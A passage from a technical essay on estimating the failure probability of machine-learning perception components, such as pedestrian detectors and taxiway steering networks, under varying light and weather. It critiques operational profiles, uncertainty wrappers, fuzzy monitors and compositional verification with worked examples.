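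The published upper bounds also don't match the published variances. For the Siemens example, the papers list an estimate of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.004899. A variance of 0.000004 means a standard deviation of 0.002, which would put the bound at about 0.0088. The listed bound follows only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation, and the bounds for the other two sets of points likewise follow only if their listed variances are standard deviations.

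| Set of points | Error on test points | Plain average of λᵢ over all cells | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

The plain average equals λ only if all cells are equally likely to occur in use. Robustness tests often report such an average anyway. For example, *TestifAI* (2026) scores a network by its mean accuracy over a set of image alterations, regardless of how common each alteration is. In the Siemens example, λ is higher than the plain average because the network's errors cluster near the middle of the square, where most of the points lie.

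All three estimates are lower than the error on the test points. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks are robust. However, if the test points are a random sample of actual use, their error rate estimates λ directly, and the two figures should roughly agree. The gap is widest for the sparse data, at almost a factor of ten, and narrowest for the dense data. A weakness in the rule for empty cells could explain this pattern. If the network misclassifies 90% of an empty cell, the majority vote makes the wrong label the reference, and the recorded error is 10%. Sparse data leave more cells empty, so more errors can go uncounted.

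### Compressing the images

An image space has too many dimensions for cells to cover it. An image in MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Splitting each pixel's range into just two parts would give 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. Density estimation also fails, because any realistic number of images is spread too thinly over that many dimensions.

Both papers therefore compress the images with a variational autoencoder, in which one network reduces an image to a few numbers and another reconstructs the image from them. They use 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and estimate the density in this compressed space. But robustness is a property of the original images, and Zhao and colleagues note that compression does not reduce the number of cells to test.

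In their 2021 experiments they tested only the cells with the highest estimated probability, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. They suggest continuing until the tested cells hold, say, 99% of the probability and assuming the worst for the rest. That would be safe, but it would add a percentage point to λ, so further testing inside the chosen cells could never support a claim that λ is as low as 1 in 10,000.

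Dong and colleagues replaced the cells with "norm balls", each containing all images that differ from one real image by at most a set amount in every pixel. They draw k balls at random, estimate the misclassified share λᵢ in each, and use the density wᵢ of the compressed image as its weight:

λ ≈ Σ wᵢ λᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The next image from the camera may fall outside all of the balls. The weights also appear to count the operational profile twice. If the images are a random sample of actual use, as the method assumes, common kinds of image already occur more often among the balls, and multiplying by the density squares their advantage. Suppose 10% of the images show dusk and the rest show daylight, and the two kinds fill regions of equal size in the compressed space, with even density within each region. Dusk then receives only 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.9²), or 1.2%, of the total weight.

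| Collection and training | Error on test images | λ, Zhao and colleagues | λ, Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 2.35% | 3.65% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial | – | – | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.53% | 23.4% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | – | – | 9.7% |

Adversarial training uses images that developers have altered to mislead the network, and it lowered λ on both collections. The networks are small and old, so the figures are useful mainly as a check on the method. For MNIST, the two versions of the method give estimates that differ by a factor of 77, although the papers list the same training and test errors. The later estimate is about 50 times lower than the test error of 2.35%, and far below that error's 95% confidence interval of about 2.1% to 2.6% on 10,000 images. Double weighting may explain much of this, since oddly written digits are both harder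 to classify and rarer. For CIFAR-10, both estimates are well above the test error. Dong and colleagues attribute this to poor robustness, because the balls contain noisy variants of each photograph as well as the photograph itself.

The method agreed with direct random sampling in one check, on a medical decision tree with only 11 inputs and 100,000 samples. No comparable check exists for the image experiments, which rely mainly on compression. The later method is also slow. At the reported 6.74 seconds per cell, testing 25,000 balls for CIFAR-10 one after another would take about 47 hours.

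### A simulated underwater vehicle

Dong and colleagues also applied the method to an underwater vehicle that inspects equipment in a simulated tank. The vehicle follows a planned route and has to recognise six kinds of object, including pipes, oil barrels and its docking cage. A misclassification could make the vehicle navigate erratically and then collide with something. In their safety analysis, they trace such chains of events to derive the highest tolerable λ from the tolerable risk for the vehicle. They propose the performance of human divers and remote operators as a benchmark, but warn that there may be too few records of it.

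For detection, each input is the frame in which an object first becomes large enough to recognise. Using one frame per object brings λ closer to a failure probability per demand than counting all frames would. λ still doesn't measure whether the detector locates the object correctly, reports it in time and keeps track of it afterwards.

The detector was YOLOv3, a predecessor of the detectors in the road tests described earlier. Each image had 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 values, which the autoencoder reduced to 8, and the balls had a radius of 0.06. Dong and colleagues report λ only as a curve that settles as the number of balls grows. Adversarial training lowered λ, but the detector's mean average precision on test images also fell, from 0.92 to 0.85, and its average precision for the docking cage fell from 0.91 to 0.71. A vehicle that must dock at the end of every mission could therefore do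 its job worse despite a better λ.

In a further trial, a real wheeled robot had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training reduced the mean average precision from 0.99 to 0.80 overall, and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues conclude that the training may have harmed reliability in this case, because the loss of ordinary accuracy outweighed the gain in robustness.

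Neither case shows how reliability depends on light. A later study in a real tank is meant to vary the light. The balls can't replace that study, because drawing a random image from a ball changes each pixel value independently. With 196,608 values the changes almost cancel out, and at a radius of 0.06 the average brightness typically shifts by less than 0.01% of the full range. At dusk, all the pixels get darker together. Sampling from the balls therefore tests robustness to fine noise, and dusk affects the estimate only through dusk images in the collection. Compression may weaken even this effect, because the reconstructed images blur the background, which removes some of the contrast and noise that distinguish a murky scene from a clear one.

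### Assumptions and replies

Fog makes it harder to defend the assumption of one true label per cell. At 100 m visibility, a black pedestrian 71 m away keeps only about 12% of their contrast against a bright horizon. If the horizon has a pixel value of 1, adding the pedestrian changes the image by at most about 0.12. Balls of radius 0.06 around the images with and without the pedestrian then touch. If the pedestrian is farther away, the balls overlap, and the same altered image would have to count as both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". Dong and colleagues reply that some separation should exist in any real classification problem, that a small r indicates a hard problem, and that testers can keep re-estimating r as labelled data arrive. In dense fog, however, re-estimating r would shrink the balls towards single images.

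They also concede that training collections seldom represent actual use, since developers often balance the classes on purpose. They propose a separate "operational dataset", which may combine records from earlier products, simulated images and weights chosen by experts. The density estimate doesn't require labels for these images, so they regard building the dataset as a manageable engineering task. They suggest paying people to supply labels for empty regions where the network performs very badly, but someone must find those regions first.

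They conjecture that inputs within a small cell differ only by noise and that a uniform distribution over them is adequate. They add that the distribution should ideally follow natural variations such as lighting, and that a safety case must justify whatever distribution it uses. They defend the overall method by doubting that any other achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions. However, λ itself can be estimated from a random sample of labelled images from actual use, without the separation distance or the density estimate, though this needs many labels.

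### Compared with weighting by condition

Weighting by condition requires labelled tests in each condition and a record of how often each one occurs. The calendar and weather stations can partly supply that record. A profile over images requires a large sample from the actual camera in use, which a manufacturer doesn't have before launch. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) warns that a public dataset is only a proxy unless someone establishes how it relates to the intended use. A software update that changes the camera's exposure rules also changes the image profile, but not the share of driving done at dusk.

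An operator can act on a table of conditions, for instance by ending operation below 10 lux. A region defined by eight compressed numbers has no name, and no instrument measures it. Engineers can look at the images with the highest λᵢ and guess what they have in common, which may reveal a problem that no table listed, such as dark coats on wet asphalt. To give the operator a rule, they still have to describe the problem in terms that someone can observe on the road.

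Recent work, such as *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), has extended operational profiles to language models, where the inputs are questions and documents. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* describes an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A plain weighted average would be 73% for an equal mix of the two and 87% for a nine-to-one mix favoring the first. The mixes in the evaluation were illustrative, not measured in use.

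Neither approach works well when the profile changes over time. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) still assumes independent demands from a stable profile. Suppose a team collects its images from June to August. With Gaussian humps, the estimated density five widths from the nearest image is at most about four millionths of a hump's peak, so snow scenes that far away contribute almost nothing to λ. Resampling the summer images doesn't widen the confidence bound to account for snow, because none of the resampled sets contains any.

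Weighting by condition shows the team that it has no test results for snow, even though it knows how often snow occurs in winter. The method can't predict how the component performs in snow, but the team can enter a failure probability of 1 for snow until it has tests. If winter only brings more of the darkness already tested, the team can update the estimate by changing the weights. A profile over images can also allow for longer nights if the team gives its night images more weight. To do that, the team needs the same information that weighting by condition uses, namely which images show night and how much winter driving takes place in the dark.

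## The view that reliability should be estimated for each situation while the system runs

Weighting by condition and profiles over images both give one failure probability for a long period of use. That figure helps a manufacturer decide whether to release a car, but it is of little use when a car enters fog. Suppose a component misses 5% of pedestrians in fog and 0.1% otherwise, and 1% of its demands come in fog. Its average failure probability is about 0.15%, but the true probability is more than 30 times that in fog and about a third lower otherwise.

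A current estimate of reliability lets the car adapt to the conditions. The stopping-distance formula in the stop-sign study gives about 56 m from 80 km/h on a dry road and about 26 m from 48 km/h. If fog reduces the distance at which the component dependably detects pedestrians to 30 m, a car travelling at 80 km/h can slow to 48 km/h so that it can still stop in time. The car can also hand over to a driver or pull in. Averaging the current estimates over a year of driving still gives an overall figure.

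### Acting on a current estimate

Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, describe several ways for a system to use such an estimate. Their example is a car that follows another and uses machine learning to estimate the road friction under the leading car. The better the leading car's grip, the harder it can brake, and the larger the gap has to be. For two cars at the same speed v, and a follower that does not accelerate while it reacts, their formula reduces to

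d = vρ + v² / (2b) − v² / (2μg),

where ρ is the reaction time, b the follower's braking deceleration, μ the friction under the leading car and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s and b = 5 m/s², the gap is 30 m for a friction of 1.0 and 16 m for a friction of 0.6. The dangerous error is an estimate that is too low.

Suppose the component estimates friction at 0.6, with an uncertainty of 2% that this is too low, and the system accepts at most 1%. The simplest design, an "uncertainty supervisor", then discards the estimate and assumes the worst case of 1.0, so the gap is 30 m. A "safety margin selector" receives an uncertainty for every possible friction value and picks the lowest value whose uncertainty is within the limit. If the uncertainty for 0.7 is 0.8%, the selector uses 0.7 and the car keeps a gap of 21 m.

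Two further designs vary the limit on uncertainty with the situation. For instance, they accept more uncertainty at low speed, where a collision does less harm. Groß and colleagues conclude from simulations that varying the limit improves performance. They also point to a rule in ISO 26262, the safety standard for faults in car electronics, against dividing situations so finely that the required level of protection drops inappropriately.

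### How an uncertainty wrapper works

Many classifiers output a confidence score with each answer. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) write in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* that these scores are mostly not probabilities and tend to be overconfident because they come from the training data. In *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, Kläs and Sembach (2019) proposed a separate component, the uncertainty wrapper, which treats the network as a black box and estimates an upper limit on the probability that the network's current output is wrong. They and their colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, have since developed it further.

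Developers first choose quality factors, which are understandable conditions that affect the input, such as darkness, rain and haze. While the car drives, a "quality model" measures each factor. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) gives a rain sensor and a neural network trained to detect rain as examples.

A network that looks for rain or fog through the same camera may fail in the rain or fog it should report. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 demands come in fog, and that the component fails on 20% of these and 0.1% of the others. If the fog detector labels a tenth of the foggy demands "clear", the "clear" group contains 9,550 demands and about 20 failures, a failure probability of 0.2%. Calibration with the same fog detector would give the right average for this group, but a car in unrecognised fog would receive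 an estimate of 0.2% when the true figure is 20%.

Instruments that work independently of the camera reduce this risk. A car can calculate the sun's height from the time and the car's location, but for fog it needs a visibility sensor or a weather report. Rain and visibility sensors can also fail, and a reading at the car may not describe the road 50 m ahead.

The next step is to train a decision tree, which sorts images by a series of simple tests, such as whether darkness exceeds a threshold. The training algorithm picks the tests that best separate correct outputs from wrong ones. Each image ends up in one leaf of the tree, and an engineer can read the path to that leaf as a description, such as "dark, light rain, no haze".

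Developers then pass held-out images through the tree and count the network's errors in each leaf. Suppose that 500 images reach the leaf "dark, light rain, no haze" and the network gets ten of them wrong. The observed error rate is 2%. For an upper confidence bound at 99.9%, the usual exact method finds the error probability u at which ten or fewer errors would have a chance of only 0.1%:

Σ C(500, k) uᵏ (1 − u)⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.001, summed over k from 0 to 10.

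The solution is about 4.8%, and the wrapper outputs this value whenever the car meets conditions that belong to the leaf.

| Images in the leaf | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0% | 3.4% |
| 200 | 4 | 2% | 7.2% |
| 500 | 10 | 2% | 4.8% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 2% | 2.7% |

A car that accepts an estimated error rate of at most 3% would use the network's output only in the leaf with 5,000 images, although two other leaves have the same observed error rate and one has no errors. A rare condition therefore gets a high estimate only because developers have few images of it. This makes the car more cautious than necessary, which is safer than not being cautious enough.

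In their traffic-sign study, Groß, Kläs and colleagues required at least 200 images per leaf and used the 99.9% confidence level (*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, 2023). Their tree could be up to eight tests deep, which allows up to 256 leaves. With that many leaves, the chance that at least one bound lies below the true error probability could reach about one in four.

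The bound also holds only if the calibration images in a leaf have the same mix of scenes as actual use. A leaf is a named condition, so the criticism of weighting by condition, including the example of dark clothing in January, also applies to leaves. If the mix is wrong, adding more calibration images with the same wrong mix would bring the bound closer to the wrong value.

### Outside the intended scope

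The leaves describe only situations for which the developers intended the component. A second part of the wrapper, the scope model, therefore estimates the probability that the current situation is outside this intended scope. It can compare the car's position with fixed boundaries, or measure how similar the current inputs are to those used in development.

In *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, a poster by Kläs and Jöckel illustrates the combined result with a sign recogniser intended for Germany that detects a 50 km/h limit in three situations. For coordinates in New York, the wrapper gives an uncertainty of "below 100%", which provides no assurance about the output. In Mannheim, it gives less than 0.2% in dry weather and less than 1.7% in rain of 7 mm per hour. Gerber and colleagues show almost the same example with 0.3% and 2.1%, so the figures are illustrations rather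 than measurements.

One formula that fits these examples counts every output outside the scope as wrong:

u = s + (1 − s)q,

where s is the probability of being outside the scope and q is the bound from the leaf. If s is 1% and q is 1.7%, the result is 2.7%. Estimating s is difficult for anything less clear-cut than a national border. Groß and colleagues built no scope model for their traffic signs, because all their images lay within the scope. Jöckel and colleagues did the same in a study of blood cells. Fraunhofer IESE has also described a way to estimate scope compliance from the statistical distance between current inputs and a representative dataset.

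### Traffic signs in one image and in ten

Groß and colleagues used 1,307 series of about 30 photographs, each series taken as a car approached a German traffic sign. They used software to add nine kinds of defect to the images, including darkness, rain, haze, backlight, dirt and a steamed-up lens. For calibration and testing, they drew the combinations of defects from 2.7 million realistic settings based on German weather records and street locations. This addresses the requirement that calibration data match use, at least for the weather, but does not show whether the artificial haze affects the network as real haze would.

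They scored the estimates with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the estimated probability of an error and the outcome, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The network misclassified 7.89% of single images, so an estimate of 7.89% for every image would score 0.0789 × 0.9211, or about 0.073. The ordinary wrapper scored 0.066, only 9% lower. In this experiment, knowing the current conditions therefore added little to knowing the average error rate, because the network still classified most images correctly in bad conditions and misclassified some in good ones.

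The version for image sequences takes ten successive images of a sign and reports the class that the network has chosen most often so far. This majority vote lowered the average error rate to 5.57%, and to 3.69% by the tenth image, when the sign is also larger in the picture. A second decision tree estimates the uncertainty of the vote. Besides the image conditions, it can use the share of images that agree with the vote, the number of images so far, the number of different classes chosen, and the summed certainty of the images that agree.

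The sequence version scored 0.036, a 32% improvement on the 0.053 scored by a constant estimate of 5.57%. Two of the four new factors, the share of agreeing images and the summed certainty, were enough to reach this score. The wrapper gave its lowest uncertainty, 0.72%, for 65.9% of cases. The ordinary wrapper's lowest value was more than twice as high and applied to about half as many cases.

Simpler ways of combining the ten estimates did worse. Multiplying them assumes that errors in successive images are independent, and the result was badly overconfident. Taking the highest of the ten was safe but too pessimistic. Taking the lowest scored 0.048 and was somewhat overconfident, because it tends to pick an estimate that is too low.

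The 0.72% is less certain than the 99.9% level suggests. The calibration images come from only 392 series, each reused with 28 different settings, with ten images from each version. A single sign therefore supplies 280 images, enough to fill a leaf. If each series counted as one independent trial, even 392 trials without an error would give a bound of 1.7%. The right bound probably lies between 0.72% and 1.7%, because the added weather varied while the sign stayed the same.

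### Dusk at the boundary of a leaf

The estimate is constant within a leaf and jumps at the boundary. Gerber and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian whose distance changes from 14.9 m to 15.1 m. The uncertainty may change sharply even though the image has hardly changed.

At dusk, the larger problem is that the estimate is constant within each leaf. On the illustrative detection curve from the staged encounters, the detector misses on 5% of demands at 10 lux and 50% at 1 lux. If one leaf covers this range and the light falls at the Buenos Aires rate, the car spends ten minutes in the leaf. If the calibration images are spread evenly over those ten minutes, the estimated miss probability stays at about 21% while the true probability climbs from 5% to 50%. The estimate is correct on average, but too high at first and far too low at the end. Narrower leaves would follow the light more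 closely, but each would need enough calibration images of its own.

Gerber and colleagues tested five smoother replacements for the decision tree. A random forest averages many trees trained on different samples of the data. In "fuzzy" and "soft" trees, an image can belong partly to several leaves, and the estimate is a weighted average over those leaves. They recorded pedestrians up to 25 m away in a driving simulator, under weather drawn from ten years of German observations, and used YOLOv3 to detect them. Calibration and evaluation each used about 400,000 data points, with a confidence level of 99.99%.

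| Method | Brier score | Part of the score due to underestimating errors |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.122 | 0.0000007 |
| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.059 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 | 0.076 |
| Fuzzy forest | 0.138 | 0.086 |
| Soft tree | 0.162 | 0.107 |
| Several soft trees | 0.163 | 0.108 |

All five methods gave smoother estimates than the plain tree, but only the random forest had a better overall score. Gerber and colleagues found that the smoother methods tended to be overconfident, and they call the choice a trade-off.

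The last column probably exaggerates the difference. This part of the score compares each estimate with the error rate among all cases that received the same estimate. A smooth method gives almost every case its own estimate, so many groups may contain a single case, and any error in such a group counts as underestimated. The soft trees' other published score components support this explanation. Taken literally, they would mean that the estimates separated correct from wrong outputs almost perfectly, which is hard to reconcile with the worst overall scores. Still, a weighted average of several leaf bounds is not a bound for any particular set of situations, so smoothing loses the property that makes the wrapper attractive for safety.

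The plain tree did much better here than the ordinary wrapper did on traffic signs. Its score was 40% below the 0.203 of a constant estimate. But the published trees use the pedestrian's distance and visibility, which the simulator supplied exactly. An example tree first tests whether the pedestrian is more than about 15.5 m away. The error rate is 46% beyond that distance and 13% within it. A real car that has missed a pedestrian has no such distance to use, so it would need another sensor to measure it, or a reliability estimate based only on light and weather.

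### Readable rules from fuzzy monitoring

Salvi, Weiss and Trapp have worked on a related approach at Fraunhofer IKS, another German research institute, and the Technical University of Munich. Their 2023 method learns how well different perception components perform in each set of conditions and adapts the system accordingly. In *New approach to mitigate the unknown environmental impact on perception* (2023), Fraunhofer IKS claims a tenfold improvement in reliability under changing rain, snow and fog for a system that combines several kinds of sensor. This is the institute's own summary, and it does not define the measure behind the figure.

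In Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, the aim is to derive rules that engineers can read. Each situation is a list of conditions, such as weather, type of road, time of day, brightness and contrast. The method groups similar situations into "dataclouds", and the average of each group is its prototype. The degree to which a situation o belongs to a datacloud with prototype p is

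μ(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²),

where σ measures the spread of the group. Membership is 1 at the prototype, 0.5 at a distance of σ and 0.2 at 2σ. A rule for each datacloud then predicts whether perception will make an error in situations that resemble the prototype. If a new situation fits no existing datacloud, it starts one of its own. The method learns from one example at a time, so a team can continue training the monitor after an update to the detector.

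Salvi and colleagues applied this method to misses by YOLOv5x6, a large version of YOLOv5, on 8,753 dashcam images from BDD. They found ten dataclouds and rated eight as reliable, including one whose prototype is an overcast city street at dawn or dusk. The two unreliable dataclouds have as prototypes a very dark city street on a clear night and an overcast city street by day. From these dataclouds, they wrote an operational design domain that allows clear, partly cloudy, overcast and snowy weather at any time of day, except for conditions in the two unreliable dataclouds. It does not include rain or fog.

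The rule for the dark street excludes the point with brightness 18.167, contrast 2.18 and clearness 0.12. An engineer can read the rule but can't tell from it how much brighter a street must be before the car may drive there. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that a single prototype may represent its group poorly.

Even for the permitted conditions, which are counted as reliable, their safety argument uses an error rate of about 23% per frame. At 40 km/h with a stopped car every 500 m, the vehicle meets 80 stopped cars an hour and would miss about 18 of them if it had only one frame of each. The argument cautiously treats every such miss as a crash, although a crash in their scenario takes 14 missed frames in a row.

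They then tested the rules as a monitor that raises an alarm when it predicts an error, and compared the monitor with other classifiers on images within the permitted conditions.

| Monitor | Images with an error and an alarm | Images with an error but no alarm | Images with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
| Naive Bayes | 18.5% | 29.0% | 20.8% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
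| Neural network | 3.3% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
| Fuzzy monitor | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |

The first two columns should add up to the share of images with an error, which should be the same for every monitor. The totals range from 40% to 47%, so the monitors may not have been tested on exactly the same images. The decision tree and the fuzzy monitor both total 41%, which makes them the fairest comparison. The tree caught nearly half of the errors, and the fuzzy monitor caught about 4%. The fuzzy monitor's alarms were slightly more accurate, but it raised very few.

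The fuzzy monitor caught none of the errors that would lead to a collision with a stopped car, and it raised false alarms on 3.2% of images. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have prevented just as many collisions, without the false alarms. The other monitors caught some of these errors, with false alarms on 39% to 77% of images. The test included only about 11 such errors, so the comparison is weak. Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor improves safety with little loss of availability, and they attribute the small gain to perception already being reliable in the permitted conditions. But perception made errors in 41% of the images, which left many for the monitor to catch.

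### Recording and monitoring an assumption of good lighting

Wrappers and fuzzy monitors need data from poor conditions to estimate reliability in those conditions. If developers have trained and tested a component only in good light, the system can still check whether the light remains good. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, covers this case. It explains how to build a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use and environment. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) published a journal version, *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*.

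Hawkins and colleagues regard good lighting as a key assumption in such a case, because the evidence for the component's safety depends on it. Developers must record the assumption and link possible violations to the system's hazard analysis. The system must monitor key assumptions throughout operation and have a way to reduce the risk if one no longer holds. In their example, a self-driving car has a pedestrian detector meant only for daylight. The car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when the light drops below a level set in the description of the operating environment.

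The example gives neither a light level nor a time for the handover. Developers could take the level from a fitted detection curve, as with the 14 lux derived earlier for 95% detection. The time matters less at dusk than in fog. At the Buenos Aires rate, the light falls by only about 4% during a ten-second handover. A car that enters a fog bank at 25 m/s travels 250 m in that time, so it has to start braking before the driver has taken over. Fog at noon may be bright, so a light sensor wouldn't detect it, and an assumption of clear air therefore needs its own record and sensor.

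Developers can also remove the assumption by extending the tests. For a vehicle meant to operate at all hours, Hawkins and colleagues suggest collecting images at all times of day, in sunlight, under cloud, on rural roads with headlights and under urban street lighting. With enough images from each condition, developers can replace the single cut-off with a separate reliability estimate for each kind of light. The car can then slow down on a dark rural road instead of handing over control at sunset.

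## The view that only errors that matter to the whole system count

Slowing down on a dark road also makes some perception errors harmless, because the car has more time to correct them. At 30 km/h, a car needs about 13 m to stop on a dry road, according to the formula from the stop-sign study. If the component misses a pedestrian 80 m away, the car has another eight seconds to detect them and still stop, but it has less than a quarter of a second if the missed pedestrian has stepped out from behind a van 15 m ahead.

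Accuracy doesn't depend on how far away a missed pedestrian is. Suppose two components each miss 5% of the pedestrians in a test where half of them stand 80 m away and half 15 m away. One component misses only pedestrians at 80 m, and the other misses only those at 15 m. Their accuracy is equal, but a car using the second component is much more likely to hit someone.

Errors can also build up. If a component misjudges a vehicle's heading, the controller steers the wrong way, and the next image comes from a worse position, where the component may be even less accurate. This cycle is a closed loop, in which perception affects the vehicle's actions and those actions change what it perceives next. Researchers who count only the errors that matter to the whole system therefore estimate the probability that it ends up in a dangerous state, using the accuracy measured in each light only as an input.

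### One confusion matrix for bright light and one for dark

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) made such a calculation for TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. From a camera image, the network estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it points. Watson and colleagues divided the distance into five bands of 3.2 m and the angle into three bands of about 23 degrees, which gives 15 states. An aircraft more than 8 m from the line, or turned by more than 35 degrees, enters an error state and stays there.

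The network got the heading right in 91.25% of the bright test images and 53.87% of the dark ones. A confusion matrix, which counts how often each true state produces each output, also shows which mistakes the network makes. For an aircraft on the line and aligned with it, the bright matrix has 964 correct outputs and 44 that wrongly report a turn to one side. The dark matrix has 499 correct outputs and 621 that report a turn to that same side, but only 14 that report a turn to the other. The errors in the dark therefore don't cancel out over time, and the controller keeps correcting in the same direction.

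A smaller example with invented figures shows how the method calculates a failure probability from such matrices. An aircraft is either centred or near the edge of the taxiway, and the network reports one or the other. Dividing each count in the matrices by its row total gives these probabilities.

| True position | Bright: "centred" | Bright: "edge" | Dark: "centred" | Dark: "edge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
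| Centred | 98% | 2% | 90% | 10% |
| Edge | 5% | 95% | 40% | 60% |

The next step adds the controller and the vehicle. If the network correctly reports "edge", the controller steers back to the centre. If it reports "edge" for a centred aircraft, the controller steers it to the edge. If it reports "centred" for an aircraft at the edge, the controller holds its course and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. In general, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ in light e is

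P_e(s, s′) = Σ α_e(y | s),

where α_e(y | s) is the probability from the matrix that the network reports y in state s, and the sum covers all outputs y that make the controller take the vehicle from s to s′. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one.

A scenario is a fixed number of steps, here two, in one kind of light. In the dark, a centred aircraft leaves the taxiway within two steps if the network first reports a false "edge" and then a false "centred", which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.40 = 4%. It ends at the edge with a probability of 9% and in the centre with a probability of 87%. In two bright steps, the probability is 0.1% for leaving the taxiway, 1.96% for ending at the edge and 97.94% for ending in the centre.

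When the light changes, the state at the end of one scenario becomes the starting state of the next. For two bright steps followed by two dark ones, the probability of leaving the taxiway is

0.001 + 0.9794 × 0.04 + 0.0196 × 0.40 = 4.8%.

The three terms represent an aircraft that fails while the light is still bright, one that is centred when it enters the dark, and one that is at the edge when it enters the dark. The same calculation gives 0.3% for four bright steps, 4.5% for dark steps followed by bright ones, and 11.1% for four dark steps.

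The example also shows why accuracy is a poor guide to which errors to fix. On a test set with equal numbers of centred and edge images, the network classifies 75% of the dark images correctly. Reducing false "edge" reports from 10% to 5% raises this to 77.5% and cuts the failure probability over four dark steps from 11.1% to 5.8%. Reducing false "centred" reports from 40% to 35% raises accuracy by the same amount but cuts the failure probability only to 9.7%.

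### Results for aircraft and a model car

For TaxiNet, Watson and colleagues used scenarios of 20 steps. They calculated the highest failure probability over a range of starting positions, since nobody knows exactly where an aircraft will start. In each column of the table, the aircraft has at least a 90% probability of starting as described. Otherwise, it may start anywhere else.

| Light | Starts centred and straight | Starts within 4.8 m of the line | Starts far to the right |
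|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
| One matrix for all images | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

Much of the 3.0% comes from the allowance for bad starts. The worst starting position has a failure probability of at least 21.5% in bright light, so a 10% chance of starting there contributes at least 2.15 percentage points. An aircraft that is certain to start centred and straight therefore has at most about a 1% chance of failing in bright light. By the same reasoning, its chance of failing in the dark is at least 50%. Darkness thus makes this failure about fifty times as likely, although it makes heading errors only about five times as frequent.

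The order of the conditions matters too. If the aircraft starts within 4.8 m of the line, the failure probability is 37.1% when the bright scenario comes first and 57.0% when the dark one does. The aircraft probably returns to the line during the bright steps and drifts further away during the dark ones. Weighting by condition would give both orders the same estimate, because each is half dark.

Using a single matrix for all images amounts to assuming that the light changes at random from one step to the next. For a centred start, this overstates the risk in bright light tenfold and understates the risk in the dark by more than 40%.

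Watson and colleagues also derived a limit for light that changes in an unpredictable order. If each scenario that begins within a given set of starting conditions fails with a probability of at most ε and otherwise leaves the aircraft within that set, then any sequence of k scenarios fails with a probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. They proved that this condition holds with ε = 0.306 for bright and dark scenarios in any order, which limits the failure probability to 52% after two scenarios and 84% after five. This limit has little practical use, and it doesn't cover all the starts in the table, since two dark scenarios from a mostly centred start can reach 55.1%. For bright light alone, they proved the condition with ε = 0.01, which limits the failure probability to 9.6% after ten scenarios.

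The method can also be applied to conditions other than light. For a simulated model car that navigates with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, the conditions were left turns, right turns and straights. Four left turns in a row had a failure probability of up to 33.8%, against 6.9% for four right turns. An average over both would not show that the car is much safer on a clockwise track.

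### From a failure budget to a requirement

Safety engineers in aviation often work in the opposite direction. They decide how often a dangerous event may occur, then divide this probability among the components to determine what each must achieve. They use a fault tree, a diagram that breaks the event down into the failures that could cause it.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) applies this to an aircraft emergency-braking system. One of the system's tasks is to warn the crew when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign, which a neural network detects in images from a forward camera. The warning can malfunction because of the display, the braking controller, other hardware or the sign detector. Pilots also look out for the signs, so the safety assessment classes a malfunction as minor and permits one in 1,000 flight hours. The fault tree allocates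 part of this allowance to the sign detector, which may fail at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000 operations.

The system confirms a sign if at least six of 12 successive detector outputs contain it, so the detector doesn't have to recognise the sign in every image. At the maximum taxi speed of 15.4 m/s, the aircraft covers about 46 m during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 m while braking. Since detection begins at 85 m, about 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, rem ­ain for the 12 outputs.

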